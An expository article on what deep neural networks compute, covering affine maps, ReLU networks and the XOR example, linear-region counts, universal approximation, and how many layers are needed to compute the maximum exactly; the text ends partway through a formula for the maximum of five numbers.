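# What deep neural networks compute: linear maps, products and elementwise nonlinear functions

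## Linear maps, elementwise functions and what happens when they are composed

A deep neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of simple steps, called layers. The input might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or a numerical code for each word in a sentence. The output might hold a score for each object the photograph could show, or for each word that could come next. The two designs that matter most here are the multilayer perceptron, which is the simplest deep network, and the transformer, which current language models are based on. Both consist mostly of two kinds of step. One kind mixes numbers by multiplying and adding, and the other applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number separately. Any number of steps of the same kind in a row can be replaced by a single step of that kind, but alternating the two kinds makes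 it possible to compute many more functions. The explanation requires only school algebra.

### Vectors, matrices and maps

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (1, 2). Adding two vectors of the same length adds their matching coordinates, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies every coordinate by that number. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another. To get each coordinate of the new vector, we multiply the entries of the corresponding row by the matching coordinates of the original vector and add the results. The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) therefore turns (1, 2) into (2·1 + 1·2, 0·1 + 3·2) = (4, 6).

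A linear map is a function f that satisfies f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) and f(cu) = c·f(u) for all vectors u and v and any number c. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear, and every linear map between lists of numbers is multiplication by some matrix. If multiplying by a matrix A sends (1, 2) to (4, 6), it sends (2, 4) to (8, 12). The function that squares the first coordinate and leaves the other alone is not linear, because it sends (1, 2) to (1, 2) but (2, 4) to (4, 4) instead of (2, 4).

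An affine map f(x) = Wx + b applies a linear map and then adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. With the matrix A and the bias (1, −1), the vector (1, 2) goes to (5, 5). This map is not linear, because it sends (0, 0) to (1, −1), and a linear map always sends zero to zero. The product x₁x₂ is not even affine. An affine map changes by equal amounts over equal steps along a straight line, but the product takes the values 0, 1 and 4 at the evenly spaced points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

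Much of the literature calls affine maps linear. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the weighted sum w·x + b "a linear function of x", as school textbooks do with y = mx + c. This does little harm, because a standard trick, which they also describe, turns an affine map into a linear one. The input gets an extra coordinate that always equals 1, and the bias becomes one more column of the matrix. The matrix with rows (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, −1), applied to (1, 2, 1), again gives (5, 5).

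A multilinear map takes several vectors and is linear in each one while the others stay fixed. A multilinear map of two vectors is called bilinear. Ordinary multiplication is the simplest example. If y is fixed at 3, xy becomes 3x, which is linear in x. But xy is not linear in the pair (x, y), because doubling (2, 3) to (4, 6) takes the product from 6 to 24, while a linear map would give 12. In two dimensions, the standard example is the dot product, u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. For instance, (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 11, and doubling one of the vectors gives 22, while doubling both gives 44. Addition is linear in the pair but not bilinear, since doubling only the 2 in 2 + 3 gives 7, not 10. Bilinear products are central to attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text.

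An elementwise function applies the same function of a single number to every coordinate: φ(x₁, x₂) = (φ(x₁), φ(x₂)). The most familiar is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined by ReLU(t) = max(0, t). It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). ReLU is not linear, because ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) = 3 while ReLU(3 − 3) = 0.

Softmax is not elementwise, because it exponentiates each number in a list and then divides each result by the sum of the results. It sends (0, 0) to (½, ½) and (0, ln 3), whose exponentials are 1 and 3, to (¼, ¾), so the first output halves even though the first input is 0 both times. Notation can hide this. Jurafsky and Martin write g for the function that ends a layer and explain that it acts on each coordinate separately, but they also use g for softmax in the output layer.

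### Stacking only one kind of step

Take two affine layers with nothing between them. The first multiplies by W₁, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and adds b₁ = (1, 0). The next multiplies by W₂, with rows (2, 0) and (1, −1), and adds b₂ = (0, 3). The input (1, 1) becomes (4, 1) and then (8, 6). Now expand the brackets:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Applying W₂ to each column of W₁ gives the columns of W₂W₁. The column (1, 0) becomes (2, 1) and (2, 1) becomes (4, 1), so W₂W₁ has rows (2, 4) and (1, 1). The combined bias is (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4). This single affine map sends (1, 1) to (2 + 4 + 2, 1 + 1 + 4) = (8, 6), as before, and it matches the two-step version on every other input too.

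Jurafsky and Martin do the same algebra with symbols and point out that it extends to any number of layers. A single affine layer can therefore compute any function that a hundred affine layers in a row can. The hundred layers may be more limited than the single layer, because if one in the middle outputs only one number, everything after it depends on the input only through that number.

The function between the layers must therefore not be affine, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) states explicitly. If it were φ(t) = 2t + 1, for example, applying it to every coordinate would be the same as multiplying by a matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, then adding a vector of 1s. This is another affine map, so composing it with the layers' affine maps would still give a single affine map.

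Elementwise functions alone fail for a different reason, which is that they cannot combine coordinates. If we apply φ to each coordinate and then ψ, the first output is ψ(φ(x₁)), which does not depend on x₂. This remains true however many elementwise steps we add, so no stack of elementwise functions can compute even x₁ + x₂, which a matrix computes with the single row (1, 1).

Affine maps can mix coordinates but cannot bend anything, and elementwise functions can bend but cannot mix. Multiplication shows how the two make up for each other. Ye uses the identity

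ab = ½((a + b)² − a² − b²).

Two linear maps with an elementwise function between them can multiply two numbers, a and b, which is a bilinear operation. The first map is a matrix that forms a + b, a and b. The elementwise function squares each of these, and the second map combines the squares with weights (½, −½, −½) to give ab. For a = 3 and b = 2, the three numbers are 5, 3 and 2, their squares are 25, 9 and 4, and the result is 6.

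### The exclusive-or function

The classic small example is exclusive-or (XOR), a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No affine map computes it. Any affine map with a single output has the form f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and so

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0).

For XOR, the left side is 0 + 0 = 0 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so the equation does not hold.

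A perceptron, an early artificial neuron, applies a step function to the output of an affine map. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert (1969) with the proof that it cannot compute XOR. The affine map would have to be negative where XOR is 0 and at least zero where XOR is 1, but then the left side of the equation above would be negative and the right side would not. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, adds a geometric proof. The segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at (½, ½), so a straight boundary between the two classes would need that point on both sides. Of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, a perceptron can compute all except XOR and its complement. In the chapter's experiment, the classical perceptron learning rule makes 100 passes over the four cases and still makes four errors in each of the last ten.

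Two ReLUs are enough to solve the problem. Let p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be p − 2q.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | p | q | p − 2q | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Jurafsky and Martin take these weights from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. (Their version puts a further ReLU on the output, which changes nothing for these four inputs.)

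Before the ReLU, the affine map sends the four inputs to three points, (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with both XOR = 1 cases landing on (1, 0). The three points lie on a straight line with (1, 0) in the middle, so no straight boundary can separate it from the other two. ReLU moves (0, −1) to (0, 0) and leaves the other points where they were. This bends the line at (1, 0), so a straight boundary can now separate that point from the others. The output p − 2q separates them because it equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the other two points.

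These weights are one solution among many. *The XOR Problem* builds another network out of step functions, with one neuron for OR, one for NOT-AND, and an output neuron that computes the AND of those two. The same chapter gives the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for XOR on binary inputs, so a single multiplication of the inputs is enough. XOR also equals (x₁ − x₂)², so one neuron can compute it if the elementwise function is squaring. One ReLU neuron cannot, because its output never falls as its weighted sum rises. To separate the classes, both weighted sums for one class would have to exceed both for the other, which is impossible because the two pairs have the same total, by the equation above.

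### The general formula

The multilayer perceptron repeats the pattern of the XOR network with more numbers and more layers. Write x for the input and φ for the elementwise function. A network with n hidden layers computes

h₀ = x,

hₖ = φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, n,

f(x) = Vhₙ + c.

The Wₖ and V are matrices, and the bₖ and c are bias vectors. Each hidden layer is an affine map followed by an elementwise function, and the output layer is only an affine map. *Classification Fields* (2026) formally defines ReLU networks in this form. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, and the width of a layer is its number of neurons. In the XOR network, n is 1, the width is 2, both rows of W₁ are (1, 1), b₁ is (0, −1), V is the row (1, −2) and c is 0.

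Authors count layers differently. Jurafsky and Martin call a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network, and Bernstein's thesis, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), likewise defines depth as the number of matrices. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, so the XOR network has depth 1.

According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the name "perceptron" comes from an architecture that Frank Rosenblatt intended as an imitation of human perception. Jurafsky and Martin call "multilayer perceptron" a misnomer because, they say, perceptrons are purely linear. A later draft of their chapter, *Neural Networks*, gives a better reason, which is that the perceptron's nonlinearity is a step function, while modern networks use other nonlinear functions.

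Four of those others come up repeatedly:

| Function | Formula | Value at −1 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| tanh | (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| GELU | t·Φ(t) | −0.16 | 0.84 |

In the last row, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most t. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the function in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). They derived it as the average result of multiplying a neuron's input t by a random 0 or 1, with probability Φ(t) of a 1. GELU resembles a smoothed ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Because of the dip, the argument against a single ReLU neuron does not carry over, and one GELU neuron can compute XOR. It does so when its weights place (0, 0) and (1, 1) on opposite sides of the dip's lowest point, where they give equal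 outputs, and place the other two inputs between them.

*Three Decades of Activations* (2024) surveys 400 activation functions. All four in the table permit universal approximation, meaning that a wide enough network can come close to any continuous function on a bounded region, so the choice among them usually depends on how well the network trains. Sigmoid and tanh have slopes of almost zero for large inputs, which leaves the training procedure with little information about which way to change the weights. ReLU avoids this problem for positive inputs, where its slope is always 1.

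The number of adjustable values grows quickly with width. For a network with d inputs, two hidden layers of widths d₁ and d₂, and one output, Ye gives the count as (d + 1)d₁ + (d₁ + 1)d₂ + (d₂ + 1). With three inputs and widths of 4 and 5, this comes to 16 + 25 + 6 = 47 weights and biases. The designer fixes the number of layers, their widths and the elementwise function before training. The weights typically start as small random numbers, and training changes only the entries of the matrices and bias vectors, usually in many small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. The formula for f therefore has the same form before and after training.

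## A ReLU network cuts its input space into regions and is affine on each

A multilayer perceptron with ReLU computes a piecewise linear function, meaning a continuous function that is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided regions of the input space. The XOR network from the previous section has only three such regions. Its output p − 2q depends on the inputs only through their sum s = x₁ + x₂:

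| Where | p | q | Output p − 2q | Slope in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s < 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < s < 1 | s | 0 | s | 1 |
| s > 1 | s | s − 1 | 2 − s | −1 |

The lines s = 0 and s = 1 divide the plane into three parallel strips, and the network is affine on each strip. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also uses an XOR network with three regions as an example. Larger networks are also affine on each region, but they have far more regions, and most of the boundaries bend.

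### One matrix for each activation pattern

For any particular input, each ReLU multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it is negative. Let D(x) be the matrix with these multipliers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For a network with one hidden layer, and with W₂ and b₂ as the matrix and bias of the output layer,

f(x) = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂D(x)W₁x + (W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂).

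The list of ones and zeros on the diagonal of D is called the activation pattern of x, and it shows which neurons are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern have the same D, so W₂DW₁ is the same matrix for all of them, and the expression in brackets is the same vector. The network is nonlinear only because D depends on x.

In the middle strip of the XOR network, D has the diagonal (1, 0), so W₂D is (1, 0). Multiplying this by W₁, whose rows are both (1, 1), gives (1, 1). The constant is 0, so the output is x₁ + x₂. In the last strip both neurons are on, so W₂DW₁ is (1 − 2, 1 − 2) = (−1, −1). The constant is 1·0 + (−2)·(−1) = 2, so the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. The pattern (0, 1) never occurs, because x₁ + x₂ is positive whenever x₁ + x₂ − 1 is.

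On the boundary between two regions, a neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0. Multiplying 0 by 1 or by 0 gives the same result, so the formulas on the two sides agree there and the function is continuous.

Each further hidden layer adds another diagonal matrix. With two hidden layers, the matrix that multiplies x is W₃D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) describes each entry of this matrix, which gives how strongly one input coordinate affects one output, as a sum over paths. Each path between the two that passes only through neurons that are on contributes the product of its weights. With both XOR neurons on, x₁ has two paths to the output, with products 1·1 and 1·(−2), which sum to −1. A ReLU network without biases is therefore multilinear in its weight matrices as long as the pattern stays fixed. For example, doubling either W₁ or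 W₂ alone doubles the output.

### Straight boundaries and bent ones

A neuron in the first layer switches between on and off where w·x + b = 0. The points that satisfy this equation form a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with d, which is a flat set of dimension d − 1.

Boundaries in later layers can bend. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a neuron in the second layer has the weighted sum ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. Where both inputs are positive, the sum is zero on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where only x₁ is positive, it is zero on the line x₁ = 1, and where only x₂ is positive, it is zero on the line x₂ = 1. Where both are negative, the sum is −1 and there is no boundary. The boundary therefore runs vertically up to (1, 0), diagonally to (0, 1) and then horizontally to the left. It bends exactly where it crosses the first-layer boundaries x₂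 = 0 and x₁ = 0. It cuts three of the four quadrants in two, which makes seven regions.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove in general that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, a later neuron's boundary lies on a single hyperplane within each region that the earlier layers create, and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. They also prove that each activation region (the set of inputs with a given pattern) is convex, so a straight segment between two of its points never leaves it. Bent boundaries can still form shapes that straight ones cannot. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network whose three first-layer lines enclose a triangle and cut the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron forms a closed ring around the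 triangle and splits each of the six outer regions, for a total of 13, whereas a fourth straight line would give at most 11.

Two neighboring activation regions can have the same affine map, for example if a later layer is entirely off in both. A network can therefore have fewer affine pieces than activation regions, although Hanin and Rolnick show that the two numbers are close for typical weights. Papers differ on which to count, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares six definitions of "linear region". Here, "region" means activation region unless stated otherwise.

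### How many regions an architecture allows

For one hidden layer, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) reduces the problem to a classical one, which is to find how many regions n hyperplanes can create. Take lines in the plane first. A new line that crosses k old lines at k different points consists of k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. The number of regions therefore grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 11. The same argument works in d dimensions, and the maximum is

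C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The XOR network has three regions instead of four because its two lines are parallel. When n is at most d, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern occurs. A network with N neurons in total can never have more than 2ᴺ regions, whatever its depth, because there are no more patterns than that.

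Depth raises the maximum because a layer can fold its input. Two neurons are enough to compute |x₁| as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), and two more compute |x₂|. Together they map all four quadrants of the plane onto one, so any boundary that the next layer draws in that quadrant appears in all four. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folding to show that a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of width n, where n is at least d, can have at least

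⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions. Here ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. In their construction, every hidden layer except the last divides its neurons equally among the d coordinates and folds each coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times, in a sawtooth. This multiplies the number of regions by ⌊n/d⌋^d per layer. The last hidden layer then cuts up the folded space as a single layer would. With two inputs and three hidden layers of width 8, the formula gives 16·16·37 = 9,472 regions, while 24 neurons in one layer give at most 301.

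The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. Measurements show that actual networks have far fewer regions than the bound allows, so it is not the rigorous explanation for the use of deep networks that Berzal (2026) takes it to be in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*.

### How many regions networks have in practice

Regions are easiest to count along a straight line through the input space. Each neuron can add at most one breakpoint to each piece of the line made by the earlier layers, so a layer of width n multiplies the number of pieces by at most n + 1. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Expressivity Saturation*. For three layers of width 32, it is 33³ = 35,937 pieces. To approach the bound, the weighted sums of later neurons would have to cross zero many times along the line, but with random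 weights they usually cross it only a few times.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, for random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the total number of neurons, whatever the depth. They then trained networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Before training, the number of regions along a line was close to the number of neurons, and it stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value during training.

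In their other paper from the same year, Hanin and Rolnick bounded the average density of regions in any number of dimensions. They argued that the total should average about Nᵈ/d!, again regardless of depth. For two inputs and three layers of width 32, this is 96²/2 = 4,608. Networks with this architecture started with about that many regions, and had at most a small multiple of that number after training to memorize random labels. With the weights chosen by Montúfar and colleagues, the same architecture has more than 34 million regions.

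Montúfar and colleagues note that a small enough change to those weights preserves every linear region, so random weights have some chance of giving as many. But that chance may be tiny, and the change may have to be very small. When Hanin and Rolnick added slight noise to the weights of a sawtooth network, most of its pieces disappeared.

More recently, Gaines and Bi counted every region of small networks they trained to sort points into three clusters. The table shows their average counts for four inputs and layers of width 16, next to the values of the two formulas above.

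| Hidden layers | Regions after training | Maximum with all neurons in one layer | Regions possible at this depth (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | about 165 million |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | about 42 billion |

The trained deep networks have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons, so having more regions cannot explain why depth is useful in networks like these. The deep and shallow networks still differ in the shapes of their regions and in how the affine maps on those regions are related. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more with training than with the range of functions a network can represent.

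The number of regions can also fall during training. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of width 32 on random points in a square with random labels, and counted the regions that overlap the square. All the networks started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, those trained on 500 points had about 4,200, while those trained on 10,000 points had about 41. The networks trained on 10,000 points had failed to form a useful boundary between the classes, so their low count reflects failed training and does not show that harder tasks need fewer regions.

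The same researchers also tested how large a network must be before training finds a function with a given number of pieces. Their networks had three hidden layers, and the target functions had one variable. For a target with 16 pieces, their bound rules out only networks with fewer than 5 neurons, but the smallest network that learned it reliably had 144. For 24 pieces, no network succeeded, including the largest, which had 192 neurons.

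### Smooth activation functions

Many current networks use smooth functions such as GELU, t·Φ(t). The formula with D(x) still holds exactly for a GELU network if the diagonal contains each neuron's value of Φ, which lies between 0 and 1. But D(x) changes continuously with x, so the network has no regions with sharp boundaries, and W₂D(x)W₁ no longer gives the network's slope. For example, at t = 1, GELU multiplies its input by 0.84, but its slope is 1.08.

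Away from zero, GELU is nearly equal to ReLU, because Φ(3) is 0.999 and Φ(−3) is 0.001. The two functions never differ by more than 0.17. A GELU network therefore looks like a ReLU network whose boundaries have widened into bands. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call the result "soft" polytopes (a polytope is a flat-sided region). A trained network fits this picture less closely when more of its weighted sums fall inside the bands, and in a wide network some probably always do. The exact counts do not carry over to GELU networks, and Gaines and Bi say that their theorems have no immediate implications for smooth activation functions.

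### Regions as units of explanation

For a single input, the local formula describes exactly how a ReLU network computes its output. The entries of W₂DW₁ are the weights on the input coordinates, and the same weights apply throughout the region, which makes regions appealing units of explanation. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) groups inputs by activation pattern to rewrite a network as a decision tree. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a method that lists all the regions and uses them to find counterfactual explanations, which are changes to an input that would have changed the output.

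Even a small ReLU network can have too many regions to list. One of Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of width 64. If the first layer's 64 hyperplanes are in general position, they create 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 18 billion billion, and the later layers cut these further. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so almost all of the regions contain no training images. For a network with 8 inputs and 128 neurons, Gaines and Bi had to stop their search after 8 million regions. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* calls a full list infeasible in general, even for small networks. It offers a faster, inexact method that gives a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is accurate.

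Estimating the number of regions is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves this for affine pieces by building a network with two hidden layers from a logical formula. The network has a single affine piece if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at least two otherwise. Combining k copies with separate inputs gives either one piece or at least 2ᵏ. Even a very rough estimate of the count would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied. This is a standard NP-hard problem, and no one knows an efficient method that always solves it.

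One way around this is to look only at the regions that contain data. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), a single region of a small network contained more than 98% of the training images in a set of clothing pictures, so one affine map describes that network on nearly all of its training data. But if almost every input has its own region, the list of regions is about as long as the list of inputs.

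The affine maps on different regions are also far from independent. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron, say neuron i, on or off, which changes one diagonal entry of D. In a network with one hidden layer, this changes the matrix W₂DW₁ by column i of W₂ times row i of W₁ and leaves the other neurons' contributions the same. In the XOR network, crossing from the middle strip to the last adds −2·(1, 1), which turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1). This change is large because there are only two neurons. In a layer with thousands of neurons, it would usually be one small term among thousands.

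Small changes add up over many crossings, but it can take relatively few crossings to get from any region to any other. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2d neighbors on average, whatever the network's width and depth. Their trained networks with five inputs and four layers of width 16 had about 5 million regions, but they estimate that about 71 crossings were enough to get between any two.

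Because neighboring regions have similar maps, Black and colleagues propose groups of nearby regions as the unit of explanation. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they recorded only whether each neuron was above or below its threshold and grouped similar patterns. They found groups with a recognizable meaning, such as different terms for the patients in a medical trial. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference appeared only after training and was larger in later layers.

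Black and colleagues also predicted that as they scaled up an internal vector of the image classifier, the predicted class would change where boundaries were dense. This was only partly right, since the class often changed where there were few boundaries. Simple directions in the same internal spaces also had mostly clear meanings, which weakens the case for the more complicated description. The researchers were not sure that the gains outweighed the drawbacks.

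*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another model's internal vectors using many neurons, only a few of which are on at a time. According to the paper, a region that fixes the state of every neuron can be too small to match a human concept, while the set of inputs that turn on a single neuron can cover several unrelated concepts. The paper also defines an intermediate unit, the set of inputs that turn on every neuron in a chosen group, whatever the other neurons do. Such a set can combine a huge number of regions, but the division into regions does not determine which neurons belong in the group, so someone has to choose them.

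## Approximating a function and representing it exactly

A network can approximate more functions arbitrarily closely than it can equal at every input. For example, a ReLU network can come as close as we like to x² between 0 and 1, but it cannot equal x² there, because the network is affine on each of its regions and x² is curved everywhere. Around 1990, mathematicians proved that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The functions that ReLU networks can equal are the piecewise linear ones, and how many layers this takes was unknown until October 2026, when the answer turned out to be two.

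### Universal approximation

Let f be a continuous function on a bounded box, such as all inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, and choose any error ε > 0. If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, then some network with one hidden layer differs from f by less than ε at every point of the box. This is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989) and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved versions of it, and Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken (1993) proved one that includes ReLU. For smooth activation functions, Perrollaz (2026) states in *GT Deep Learning* that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

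None of the conditions is there for convenience:

- If the activation function is t², one hidden layer computes only polynomials of degree at most 2, however many neurons it has. On the interval from −1 to 1, no such polynomial stays closer than 1/8 to |x|.
- If f jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous function cannot stay within less than ½ of it on both sides of the jump.
- If the domain is the whole line, a ReLU network cannot follow sin x, because the network is affine beyond its last breakpoint.
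- If the width has a fixed limit, so does the number of breakpoints, and the error cannot become arbitrarily small.

With one input, we can build the approximation by hand. Three ReLUs make a "hat":

hat(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1).

This function is 0 up to t = −1, rises to 1 at t = 0 and falls back to 0 at t = 1. It stays at 0 after that because the slopes of the three terms add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Replacing t by (x − c)/h moves the peak to c and makes the hat extend a distance h on each side.

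We place hats at equal distances h and multiply each one by the value of f at its peak. At each peak all the other hats are 0, so the sum equals f there. Between two neighboring peaks, the sum is the straight line that joins the two values. For x² between 0 and 1 with h = ¼, five hats have the heights 0, 1/16, 1/4, 9/16 and 1. The largest error is 1/64, halfway between peaks, and halving h divides it by four. Neighboring hats share ReLUs, so seven ReLUs are enough for all five. For any continuous function on a bounded interval, we can choose h small enough that f changes by less than ε over any distance up to h, which keeps the error below ε too.

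Any polynomial in several inputs is a combination of powers of weighted sums, just as the product of two numbers is a combination of squares of weighted sums. Each power is a function of a single number, so hats can approximate it, and all the hats fit into the same hidden layer. By a theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a bounded box, so networks do too.

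The theorem doesn't specify how large the network must be. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues point out in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) that the approximation may take many neurons. A grid with ten points along each axis has ten points for one input but a million for six, so matching f at every grid point soon becomes impractical.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no way to find them, and training can fail to find them. For example, 25 ReLUs in a single hidden layer can exactly represent the kind of 24-piece function that none of Qi and colleagues' networks learned. Finding the best weights for a given set of examples is computationally hard even with one hidden layer.

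### Piecewise linear functions and the maximum

A piecewise linear function of one variable is an affine function plus one ReLU for each breakpoint, with each ReLU multiplied by the change in slope at its breakpoint. A function with 24 pieces has 23 breakpoints, and the affine part takes two more ReLUs because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the total is 25. One hidden layer can therefore represent every piecewise linear function of one variable.

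The same class of functions appears with more inputs, but depth begins to matter. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) credit Arora and colleagues (2018) with the theorem that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. That every ReLU network is piecewise linear follows from its activation patterns. The converse relies on a result by Wang and Sun (2005), who showed that every piecewise linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form

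± max(ℓ₁(x), …, ℓ_{d+1}(x)),

where each ℓ is an affine function. The hat is an example with d = 1, since it equals max(t + 1, 0) − max(t, 0) − max(t, 0) + max(t − 1, 0).

This makes the maximum the hardest case in terms of depth. Given a network that computes the maximum of d + 1 numbers, we can build a wider network of the same depth for any piecewise linear function of d inputs. We place copies of the original network side by side, merge the affine functions into the first layer and use the output layer to add the results with the right signs.

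For two numbers, the maximum is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), because the ReLU adds the difference when a is larger and adds nothing otherwise. A network with one hidden layer of three neurons can compute this exactly. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b), and the other two compute ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b), whose difference is b. Networks with a smooth activation function such as GELU can only approximate the maximum, because they compute smooth functions and the maximum has a kink where a = b.

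A network can find the largest of four numbers by comparing them in pairs. For (3, 7, 5, 2), the first hidden layer finds the larger number in each pair, 7 and 5, and the second finds the larger of these, 7. This method uses three hidden layers for eight numbers, and log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, for n numbers.

One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, as Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017. If it could, fixing the third number at 0 would give a network with one hidden layer for max(x₁, x₂, 0). This function has three affine pieces, which meet along three rays from the origin. The rays run down the vertical axis, left along the horizontal axis, and diagonally up to the right, where x₁ and x₂ are equal and positive. But a neuron in the hidden layer bends the output along an entire line, by the same amount everywhere on it. If several neurons share a line, their combined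 bend is also constant along it. The network's output therefore cannot bend along a ray and stop bending at the origin, as max(x₁, x₂, 0) does.

### How many hidden layers the maximum needs

Arora and colleagues combined the tournament with Wang and Sun's theorem and concluded that log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough to represent every piecewise linear function of d inputs exactly. In *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Hertrich, Di Summa and colleagues conjectured that no construction can do this with fewer layers.

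They had some evidence, a computer-assisted proof that a network with two hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of five numbers if every neuron's output bends only where two of the numbers are equal. The restriction seemed natural because the maximum itself bends only at such places, so any other bends would have to cancel out. But they also found that networks with two or more hidden layers can represent functions that are not combinations of tournaments of the same depth.

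Results for networks with restricted weights also support the conjecture. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved it for integer weights in 2023. In *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks with Bounded Depth* (2025), Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that networks whose weights are decimal fractions need a depth that grows at least as fast as log₃ n.

Bakaev and colleagues then refuted the conjecture with a formula for the maximum of five numbers:

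2·max(x₁, …, x₅) = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄,

where

Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄),

Rᵢⱼ = max(Q, xᵢ + xⱼ),

P₁ = max(Q, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)).

The formula pairs x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. P₂, P₃ and P₄ are like P₁, but compare x₂, x₃ and x₄, respectively, with the two numbers in the other pair.

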